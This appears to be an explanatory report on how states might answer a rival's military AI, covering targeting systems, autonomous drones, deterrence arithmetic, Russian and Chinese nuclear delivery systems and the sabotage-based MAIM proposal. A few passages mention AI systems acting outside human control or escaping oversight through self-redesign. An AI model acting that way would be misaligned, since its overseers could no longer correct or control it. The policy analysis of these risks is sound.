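# Countering a rival's military AI: nuclear deterrence, strategic weapons and early arms control

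## What a rival's military AI threatens, and the ways to answer it

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence for military tasks such as recognising targets, analysing intelligence, planning operations, attacking and defending computer networks, and controlling weapons. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons, because AI works by improving other equipment and routines.

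A government that sees a rival adopt military AI may fear losing battles because the rival's forces find targets sooner and decide faster. It may also fear total defeat, since the rival might build AI so broadly capable that no existing defence, including nuclear weapons, could hold it back. Wars now under way provide evidence about the first threat, while the case for the second rests on arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. A remedy for one threat may not help with the other.

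### Better performance in battle

One of the fullest public records comes from Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US commanders chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then suggests the best unit, line of attack and munition for hitting a given target. Since late 2024 Maven has also used Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, and commanders can ask the combined system for a ranked list of targets such as missile batteries. After a strike, the system reviews the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

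US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and the White House tally that Klare cites passed 13,000 after 38 days. It is harder to say how much of that pace came from AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, claimed that AI tools turn hours or days of work into seconds and that humans make every final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he did not name the tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a more concrete example from some years earlier, when a US Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026),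 cites a general who credits AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. Most of these figures come from the armed forces that bought the tools, which is a reason to treat them as rough.

Officers decide whether to act on Maven's recommendations, but an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators sent the drone towards the station, but onboard software trained to recognise propane tanks picked the final target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of its target. This account comes from Ukrainian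 officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage, so it is largely one side's evidence, though the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that photographs of the recovered hardware showed its modules.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the half-dozen drones in the group gave off no radio traffic, which leaves a defender no control link to jam, and the computing module sells for a few hundred dollars. Both features help explain the appeal of such weapons. Ukraine also uses autonomous drones. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that Ukraine's Hornet drones now fly to a rough area more than 100 miles away and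 look for military targets there.

Much other military use of AI is routine. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media for *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) that the Pentagon uses AI largely to forecast maintenance and move supplies. Lonergan notes that AI can also help cyber attackers find weaknesses and write code to exploit them, and help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses.

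None of this has yet given anyone a quick victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, O'Connor wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). In July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of strikes for success. Striking quickly also carries risks. On the first day of the war, a US missile destroyed a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. It is unclear whether AI contributed. Klare reports that out-of-date intelligence maps are the most likely cause, while O'Connor cites media accounts that also blame over-reliance on AI. Russia's automatic target recognition still makes many errors, according to an analyst in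 UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

Iran is a lopsided test, since it faced a far stronger air force and has no nuclear weapons. Between two evenly matched armies, saving a few minutes on every strike might decide a campaign. So far, though, the advantage shown in these wars has been enough to raise the other side's losses, which is far less than it would take to end its independence.

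### A decisive advantage from general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) uses the term for AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers.

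*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the "dominance doctrine", the view that a lead in AI software will become a decisive military lead. In this view, AI systems first take over AI research. Human researchers then no longer set the pace, and a small lead grows because the better system also does the better research. The leading state next uses its systems to develop drone swarms, missile defences, and cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of reply. Eventually it can neutralise any opponent cheaply and force every other AI programme to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, expects the advantage to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

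The argument depends on several steps that could fail. Research might run short of computing power or energy, though proponents reply that AI would speed up the design and production of chips. The leading state must also keep control of its own systems. The doctrine assumes it will, but many AI researchers doubt this. Finally, factories must build the new weapons, and crews must learn to use them, before a rival reacts.

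Mitre, of the research organisation RAND, presented a more cautious version to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he and his colleague Joel Predd had published in February. They list five problems that AGI would pose for national security, two of which directly concern a rival's lead.

A "wonder weapon" is a capability that appears suddenly and gives a large advantage to whoever has it first. Mitre's example is AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that it allows a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. He asks what Washington would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. The victim of such a cyber strike would still have its submarine-launched missiles. To disarm a nuclear power, the attacker would also have to reach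 those weapons or the people and systems that order their launch.

A slower danger is a "systemic shift", in which AGI might change what wins wars in general, for instance by favouring those who search over those who hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Mitre draws on Horowitz's historical work, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. CSET's two case studies of US military planning illustrate the difficulty of adoption. The main obstacle to AI support was access to data, much of which individual units kept in slides and home-made spreadsheets. A state that trails in AI research has time to catch up in military use if systemic shifts are the main danger, but it may have no time if wonder weapons are.

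The other problems on the list extend beyond the contest between states. Non-experts could learn from AI how to build dangerous weapons, AI systems could act on their own outside human control, and the race between states could cause instability. Mitre's point about instability matters for every response to a rival's AI. Governments act on what they believe a rival can do, so a false belief that a wonder weapon is coming could start a war as surely as a true one.

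### How deterrence works

Deterrence prevents an act by convincing the opponent that the act would not be worthwhile. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose account Lonergan follows, described deterrence as a mix of threat and assurance, in which the opponent must understand and believe the threat, and also believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back.

Suppose, for example, that a state values a neighbour's province at 100 and thinks an invasion has an 80 percent chance of success. Its expected gain is 0.8 × 100 = 80. The defender threatens a reprisal that would inflict a loss of 400, but the attacker thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the defender will carry it out. The expected loss is 0.1 × 400 = 40, which is less than the expected gain, so the invasion still looks worthwhile to the attacker.

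The defender can fix this through deterrence by punishment, which raises the attacker's expected loss, or deterrence by denial, which lowers its expected gain. If the defender makes the reprisal more believable, so that the attacker puts its chance at 25 percent, the expected loss rises to 100 and the invasion is no longer worthwhile. If the defender instead fortifies the border until the chance of success drops to 30 percent, the expected gain falls to 30, and even the original, doubtful threat, with its expected loss of 40, is enough to deter the attacker.

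Deterrence also depends on assurance, the attacker's belief that it will be spared if it holds back. Suppose the attacker believes in the 25 percent threat but also sees a 10 percent chance that the same blow will fall if it stays at home. Invading then adds only 15 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 60. That is less than the gain of 80, so deterrence fails even though the threat is as strong as before. In Lonergan's view, AI can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. A reprisal that machines carry out at great speed is easier to believe in but harder to call off, and an opponent that doubts whether anyone can call it off has less reason to hold back.

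### What keeps a nuclear balance stable

Nuclear deterrence is the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment. It depends on a second-strike capability, which means having enough nuclear weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. States seek this capability by putting missiles in submarines, which are hard to find, on mobile launchers, which are hard to track, or in hardened silos, which only a very close hit can destroy.

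A counterforce strike is an attack on the opponent's nuclear forces, meant to prevent or limit that retaliation. In the invented case above, suppose the attacker could first destroy nine-tenths of the retaliatory forces. Its loss from retaliation would fall from 400 to 40, the expected loss at a 25 percent chance would fall to 10, and the threat would be nearly worthless. Real nuclear damage would not fall in proportion to the forces destroyed. A handful of surviving warheads could still destroy a handful of cities, a greater loss than almost any prize could justify, so a counterforce strike has to be close to perfect before it tempts anyone.

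An attacker could also target the link between leaders and weapons. This link, called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), consists of the people and systems used to decide on a launch and transmit the order, including warning satellites and radars, command posts, and the radio links to submarines and missile crews. If a state cannot tell it is under attack or cannot reach its crews, it cannot use its missiles even if they are intact.

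A nuclear balance is stable when neither side could gain by striking first and each knows that the other could not. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike possible. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state which believes its deterrent is about to become useless may feel that it has to strike while it still can. That could happen even if Fearon is right about the technology.

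### What arms control limits, and when a race becomes hard to stop

Arms control means agreements between states to limit the development, possession, number or use of weapons. Test bans limit development. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids possession of germ weapons. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, by its own counting rules, until it expired in February 2026. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted the use of poison gas without limiting arsenals. For AI, a limit on development might cap the computing power used to train a model, and a limit on use might require a human decision before any nuclear launch.

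Confidence-building measures are a weaker tool. They are voluntary steps, such as hotlines, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. War on the Rocks (2026) counts the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 as one of these measures.

Early arms control means limits that states agree on before a weapon enters service or before rivals have built up stocks of it. The argument for acting early is that an arms race gets harder to stop as it goes on. Governments commit money to the weapon years ahead, factories and their workers come to depend on orders for it, and the armed services retrain around it until they no longer know how to do the job without it.

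Some of this has already happened with military AI and related weapons. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports Fedorov's statement that drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes. That figure includes piloted drones, but autonomy is an upgrade to the same machines, and no Ukrainian government could trade them away during the war. Russia plans to build more long-range drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI into them, according to UNN.

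The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is a smaller example of how dependence makes military AI hard to give up. President Trump ordered the government to phase out the company's tools within six months, after a dispute over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Commanders had come to depend on the system, and the Pentagon kept using it until it could find a replacement, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA käytti Iranissa uutta sotatekoälyä*, a Finnish report that draws on the Washington Post. Trump's order removed a supplier, and other companies stepped in. A treaty that removed the function itself would be much harder to accept. States have given up weapons in service before, so dependence makes a limit harder to achieve but doesn't rule one out.

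### Four answers

A state that relies on nuclear retaliation counts on the rival deciding that no lead in AI is worth losing its own cities. A state that threatens the rival's AI projects, as in the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), aims to stop a dangerous system before anyone can finish it. A state can also pursue denial, which means staying ahead and countering the rival's systems so that the rival doesn't expect to win with them. Finally, agreeing on limits before the weapons are in service would spare both sides an arms race. Governments have tried to do this for autonomous weapons in years of talks at the United Nations.

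The people who hold these views disagree first about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. If it could, that country could no longer rely on retaliation, and the case for sabotage or for racing faster would be stronger. They also disagree about whether treaties signed early have held better than those signed late, whether anyone can verify a limit on software that civilian offices also use, and how much the military powers would ever agree to.

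## Relying on nuclear retaliation and the weapons that deliver it

A nuclear-armed state may be able to tolerate falling behind in AI. James Fearon argues this in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published in September 2025 with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He thinks no form of AGI would let a state conquer a nuclear power. He uses the term broadly, for anything from current language models to superintelligence, because people have predicted a military revolution from all of them.

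### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon starts from a point Schelling made in the 1960s. For most of history, an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could do much harm to the people behind it. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy an enemy's cities even as its own army collapses, so winning on the battlefield no longer protects the winner.

Wealth and conventional strength then no longer determine which states survive. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population less than half the size of South Korea's, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to hold off any of the three. Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. He adds that the far larger US arsenal has given Washington no noticeable power to make the Kim government stop building nuclear weapons.

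The comparison between North Korea and Iran is less clear-cut than it looks. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, but nobody had invaded it in the previous half-century, when it relied on a treaty with China and artillery within range of Seoul. The American campaign against Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, is stronger evidence for Fearon's argument, although one pair of cases can't settle much.

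Nuclear powers still have crises with each other, but Fearon thinks nuclear weapons have changed how states win them. A state with a stronger army could once defeat an opponent that cared more about winning. In a nuclear crisis, states compete as if in an auction. They bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons, and the side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army.

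In an invented example, two nuclear powers dispute an island that the stronger one values at 10 and the weaker one at 40. Each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A state that refuses to back down gains the prize, V, unless war breaks out, which happens with probability p, in which case the state loses C. Standing firm is worthwhile if (1 − p)V is greater than pC, which means p must be less than V/(V + C). The stronger state will therefore accept a risk of up to 10/1,010, about 1 percent, and the weaker one up to 40/1,040, nearly 4 percent. If the weaker state pushes the risk to 2 percent, the stronger one should give way, even though it would win any battle for the island.

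If the stronger state instead marches on the weaker one's capital, a government that values its own survival at 1,000 would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Few invaders would want to match that risk.

Even if AI let a state win every battle with drone swarms and grow its economy several times faster than its rival's, neither V nor C would change unless AI also protected that state from nuclear retaliation. Fearon sees only two ways to do that: a strike that destroys the rival's nuclear forces before it can use them, or a nearly perfect defence against whatever the rival launches. He considers both very unlikely, and the rest of his argument depends on that judgement.

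### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

Goldstein and Salib (2025), a philosopher and a law professor, argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the race to build AGI looks much less attractive whether or not AI could disarm a nuclear power. They don't claim to know whether it could. They define AGI as OpenAI's charter does, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

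If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world. It could win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly, and it might start more of them. If the United States lost the race, it could no longer police distant regions, but it could still protect its own territory.

If AGI threatens to break deterrence, every country is in danger, including the winner of the AGI race. A state that expects to lose its deterrent will take great risks to keep it. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States, where the president alone can order a launch, might give that power to more people in case AI-guided drones killed the president. Other states might build "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically unless someone sent a coded signal at regular intervals. A desperate government could threaten to cause a nuclear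 winter by blowing up a hidden stockpile on its own soil, and missile defence would not help because no missiles would be launched.

The argument is strong for the transition but weaker for the period after it. Once a state had disarmed every rival, its own citizens might be quite safe from nuclear attack, and a believer in AI dominance could decide that this safety was worth a few dangerous years. Deterrence could also weaken without failing completely. AI might cut the number of warheads that would survive a first strike from hundreds to a dozen, which would probably still deter an attack in peacetime but might not in a crisis.

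### Getting past a missile defence

In the past, states have doubted their ability to retaliate, mostly because of missile defence, and have responded by building weapons to get around it. Fearon expects a state behind in AI to do the same.

An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes, then releases warheads that coast through space on a predictable arc. The flight takes about half an hour. The main American defence against such missiles consists of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to hit the warheads while they coast. Radars track each object, computers predict its path, and the interceptor flies to a point on that path to collide with it.

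In space, where there is no air, a light balloon decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead until they reach the atmosphere and drag slows the balloon. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, describe a Russian video that shows the Voevoda, a heavy missile that entered service in 1988, with room for 14 objects. They think ten places are for warheads and four for decoys. If the defender fires two interceptors at each object, two Voevodas without decoys would use up 40 of the 44 interceptors, and two with decoys that the radar can't tell from warheads would require 56. Decoys and other penetration aids, such as jammers, have been in service for decades, although nobody has used them in a nuclear attack. AI should help defenders pick out the real warheads and help attackers design better decoys.

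Russia is also developing the Yars-M, a missile whose warheads would each have a small engine and separate earlier in flight. That would give the defender less time to deal with them as a group. Kristensen and colleagues believe Russia has already tested it.

A rocket accelerates a hypersonic glider to great speed. The glider then skims along the upper atmosphere and can turn on the way, so the defender's computers can't extrapolate its path. It also flies too low for interceptors that work only in space, and it appears late on ground radar because the curve of the Earth hides low objects. An object at height h comes into view at a distance of roughly √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. A warhead 1,200 km up is visible from about 4,000 km away, but a glider at 50 km is visible from only about 800 km. At 6 km per second, the glider covers that distance in a little over two minutes.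 Satellites can still detect the heat of the launch, so the defender would know that something was coming but not exactly where it was headed.

In fractional orbital bombardment, a rocket puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it has gone once around the Earth. The warhead can come from any direction, including over the South Pole, and so avoid radars that face north. The Soviet Union kept such missiles in service from 1969 to 1983. The Financial Times reported that in 2021 China sent a glider around the world on a rocket of this type, and that the glider landed some two dozen miles from its target. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Neither China nor Russia is known to have an orbital bombardment system in service today.

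The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a weapon that never completes an orbit breaks that rule, which may be one reason the idea of such weapons has survived.

Other weapons never enter space. A cruise missile flies like a small aircraft, so low that a ground radar might not detect it until it was about 25 km away. Most cruise missiles lack the fuel to cross an ocean, but Russia's Burevestnik has a small nuclear reactor instead of a fuel tank, which in principle lets it fly around radars and air defences for most of a day. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, would cross the ocean underwater, where missile interceptors cannot reach it, so a defender would have to find and sink it like a submarine. Fearon notes that Russia could carry Poseidons on submarines or perhaps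 leave them on the seabed in advance.

### Russia after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Russia has spent more than twenty years developing weapons to protect its ability to retaliate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had kept American and Soviet missile defences small, but the United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave, and its withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Observador's *Putin apresenta míssil de cruzeiro nuclear "único no mundo"* (2025) traces Russia's decision to develop the Burevestnik directly to that withdrawal. Kristensen and colleagues agree that Russian leaders have long seen American missile defence as a threat to their ability to retaliate. They also list other motives: national prestige, the wish to match the United States, and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces. Missile defence was probably the main reason for some of these projects,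 though for others it was mainly an excuse.

In his annual address in March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented new weapons that he said no defence could stop. PRO TV Chișinău's *Armele nucleare cu care Putin amenința Occidentul, în impas*, a Moldovan review of what became of them, counts six. Russia has used two of them in Ukraine with conventional warheads, the Kinzhal air-launched ballistic missile and the Zircon hypersonic cruise missile. Ukraine says it has intercepted several Kinzhals, which Russia had called impossible to intercept.

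The Avangard, a glider carried by an intercontinental missile, entered service in 2019. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen et al., 2026) lists 12 of them, each with one warhead. Russia claims that the Avangard flies at more than 20 times the speed of sound, but nobody has independently confirmed this.

The Burevestnik has a much worse record. In August 2019, an explosion near the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen. Russia never named the weapon. American officials said it was a Burevestnik, and Kristensen and colleagues attribute the deaths to a failed attempt to recover one from the sea. PRO TV Chișinău cites a count by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, of at least 13 tests with only two partial successes.

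The missile apparently worked in a test on 21 October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, said it flew 14,000 km in about 15 hours, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed the flight, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus' *Росія готує нові випробування ядерного "Буревісника"*. The reported figures give an average speed of about 930 km an hour, roughly that of an airliner. Fighters could shoot down a missile that slow if they found it, so its survival depends on avoiding detection.

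Russia may have tried another Burevestnik launch since then. In August 2026, both of its Il-976 aircraft, which track missile tests, flew to the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya. *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (The Insider, 2026) quotes an analyst who said this could mean another launch. No result is public. Kristensen and colleagues found from satellite photographs that builders had finished only four of nine suspected launcher garages at a probable base north of Moscow by March 2026.

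Russia began underwater trials of its Poseidon torpedo in December 2018. It apparently aborted a test in November 2022, launched a mock-up two months later, and tested the torpedo again in October 2025. Kristensen and colleagues did not think Poseidon was operational as of March 2026, although Russia plans to deliver it to the navy in 2027. One submarine that can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes is in service, and Russia launched a second submarine in November 2025.

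The Sarmat is the most traditional of the group and the one that matters most to the size of Russia's force. This heavy missile, meant to replace the Voevoda, will probably carry up to ten warheads plus penetration aids. The commander of Russia's missile forces says it can fly over either pole, which would let it avoid north-facing radars without going into orbit. It flew successfully in April 2022. A test in September 2024 badly damaged its launch silo, and no further flight is known to have succeeded until 12 May 2026, when Russia announced that a Sarmat had hit its target range about 5,700 km away. No Sarmat was on duty in March 2026, but PRO TV Chișinău, relaying Newsweek, says recent satellite images suggest the missile may soon enter service.

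Another weapon would attack the satellites that a technologically stronger rival depends on. In February 2024, American officials disclosed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and later said it involved a nuclear device. On 23 November 2026, German media reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, called Sputnik-S, within weeks. German officials would not confirm this, and the Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*).

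If the reports are right, Sputnik-S would plainly breach the Outer Space Treaty, quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Pearl Harbor in space’* (2026). US Space Command head General Stephen Whiting estimates that a nuclear explosion in orbit would disable about a third of all satellites in low Earth orbit within hours or days, and gradually the rest. Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO intelligence warns Russia may launch nuclear-armed Sputnik-S satellite in December* cites a US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that there would be almost no way to stop the weapon once it was in orbit. Western forces use satellites more than Russia does, so they would lose more. Targeting systems such as Maven would lose some of the satellite images they use.

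Russia's record partly supports Fearon. It shows that a state which fears for its deterrent will look for ways to evade the defences that threaten it, but also that this can be slow. Of the intercontinental weapons that Putin presented in 2018, only the Avangard was clearly in service by late 2026, and its 12 warheads are less than 1 percent of Russia's roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads. Russia's ability to retaliate still comes almost entirely from large numbers of ordinary missiles, which 44 interceptors could not have stopped anyway. If AI threatened those missiles within two or three years, a twenty-year programme to counter the threat would finish too late.

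### More warheads in more places

A larger arsenal is a simpler remedy because it requires no new technology. Suppose a first strike destroys 90 percent of a state's warheads and missile defences stop three-quarters of the rest. Five warheads would get through from an arsenal of 200, compared with 15 from an arsenal of 600 and 25 from an arsenal of 1,000.

China has moved in this direction. The US Defense Department's annual report on China's armed forces put the country's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020. The December 2025 edition put it in the low 600s through 2024 and still expected more than 1,000 by 2030, although it noted that production had slowed. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads, about seven times as many as China. The figures for China are outside estimates because Beijing publishes none.

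The growth in launch sites is just as important. In 2021, researchers found three new missile fields in northern and western China, with roughly 320 silos between them. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. An attacker that wanted to be sure of destroying the missiles might aim two warheads at each silo, or about 640 in all, and might have to target the empty silos too because it couldn't be certain which they were. China also fired a missile into the Pacific in July 2026, its third such test since the 1980s. A Perry World House paper on AI and nuclear risk describes China's reasons for expanding its forces as still uncertain. The build-up would be consistent with a wish to survive an American first strike or to stand up to Washington over Taiwan. It began before most governments took AGI seriously, so it is weak evidence of how China would react to AI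 in particular.

Russia could expand its deployed arsenal faster than China could, since it already has spare warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that, when New START lapsed, Russian officials promised to keep to its limits as long as the United States did. If Russia abandoned that promise, it could increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent, according to Kristensen and colleagues. It could load the extra warheads onto its bombers in hours or days, its submarines in months, and its land-based missiles over several years.

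Spreading weapons out helps them survive a first strike, not get past a missile defence. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled deep into the country, destroying seven Tu-95 bombers, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles. Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95s to a base in the far east and scattered its other heavy bombers. Fearon mentions a stranger idea from the political scientist Andrew Lim. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarines could not follow.

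Smuggling could also help a state retaliate. Fearon suggests that a state that lost faith in its missiles might hide small nuclear devices inside a rival's territory, bringing them in much as traffickers bring in drugs. This would defeat any missile defence. If the rival found one, though, the discovery might well start the war that the devices were meant to prevent.

### What nuclear threats do not deter

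A country can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invader because it would have little left to lose. The threat quickly loses credibility when less is at stake. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American nuclear arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities for a country it had no treaty duty to defend. They also doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

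Even direct attacks on a nuclear power can fall below the threshold for nuclear retaliation. In May 2025, India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that lasted several days, but neither side used nuclear weapons. Russia's published 2024 doctrine says Russia may use nuclear weapons if an enemy disrupts its nuclear forces by disabling critical infrastructure, or if it detects a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. Ukrainian drones later burned nuclear-capable bombers on Russian runways, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The attack may have fallen just outside the doctrine's wording, because the drones took off inside Russia. More likely, when a government's survival isn't at stake, it won't use nuclear weapons just because its doctrine allows it to.

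Surprise makes small gains harder to deter. In the hypothetical island dispute, both states had to decide how much risk to run before either held the island. If AI-guided forces seized it overnight, the weaker state would have to start a new crisis to get it back. Fearon accepts that the first country to master AI on the battlefield might take marginal territory this way, for example if China began an attack on Taiwan by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. Over time, he expects AI to favour defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground exposed to improved sensors and weapons. Ukraine's experience with drones fits that expectation, but a later advantage for defenders would not help a country that had already lost an island in a surprise attack.

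Nuclear threats are also poorly suited to deterring cyber attacks, because the victim may not know for weeks who was responsible, and a government can hardly threaten to destroy a city over a power cut that might have been an accident. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that covert attacks weaken deterrence by punishment. AI could make such attacks cheaper and more frequent without any single one justifying a nuclear reply. Nuclear threats are similarly weak against propaganda and against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, which Fearon considers a greater danger than conquest. A terrorist group may have no territory to retaliate against.

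A country in slow economic decline never has an occasion to make a nuclear threat. If AI made a rival's economy several times larger over twenty years, the rival would gain allies, markets and influence without crossing a border. Fearon is right that this wouldn't enable the rival to march into a nuclear power's capital. But the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it fell apart in 1991, and they were no help against economic failure or its republics' wish to leave.

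Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most countries must rely on an ally's promise to retaliate for them or do without nuclear deterrence. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to help protect other European states. Those states still have to trust that a French president would risk a nuclear attack on France to defend them.

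### Cost, imitation and shorter warning

New nuclear weapons compete with conventional forces for money and factories. Russia says it has replaced about 90 percent of its Soviet-era intercontinental missiles, but that figure has not changed since 2023. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the war in Ukraine has taken priority. The Burevestnik and the Poseidon have occupied engineers and test ranges for years but add little to Russia's already devastating ability to retaliate. A Washington analyst cited by Focus thinks the Burevestnik is mainly meant to put psychological pressure on the West.

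Kristensen and colleagues believe that Russia's modernisation and its nuclear threats during the war have contributed to decisions by France, Britain and the United States to increase their arsenals. The United States has also begun work on Golden Dome, a much larger missile defence that President Trump announced in January 2025. Russia can now cite Golden Dome as proof that it needed the new weapons after all. An AI lead that seemed to threaten a rival's ability to retaliate could set off the same cycle of buildup, even if the threat turned out to be exaggerated.

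Some of the remedies also leave leaders less time to think. Russia keeps its silo-based and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. A launch order from Putin reportedly needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. If a glider cuts radar warning to a couple of minutes, or an orbital weapon arrives from a direction that few radars cover, a government may decide to launch on the first sign of an attack, or let lower-ranking officers decide. Several of Russia's shorter-range missiles add to the danger because they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the country under attack can't tell which until the missile lands.

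These dangers vary a lot between weapons. A Burevestnik would take most of a day to fly as far as it did in October 2025, and a missile submarine can wait for weeks before it fires, so neither is much use for a sudden first strike. Gliders and orbital weapons are better suited to a sudden strike. A state that only wants to be sure of retaliating has good reason to spend its money on submarines, mobile launchers and decoys rather than on faster weapons.

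## Threatening the rival's AI projects

Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but a rival that is training a powerful AI system hasn't attacked anyone yet. If the system proves as strong as some people expect, its first victims may be unable to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states would act sooner, by sabotaging any rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. They argue that the prospect of sabotage could deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

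Their proposal is about superintelligence, which they describe as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not address targeting software such as Maven or the drones in Ukraine.

### Why a rival might not sit still

MAIM and the dominance doctrine both stem from the fear that a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect this to happen through "intelligence recursion", meaning AI that does AI research entirely by itself. Fearon doubts that any such lead would let a country disarm a nuclear power, but a government could be frightened even if it is not sure he is wrong.

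Promises would do little to reassure a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Even America's allies might want its project stopped, because a system that redesigns itself with little human oversight could escape everyone's control.

Rivals would also have the means to interfere. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja write that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

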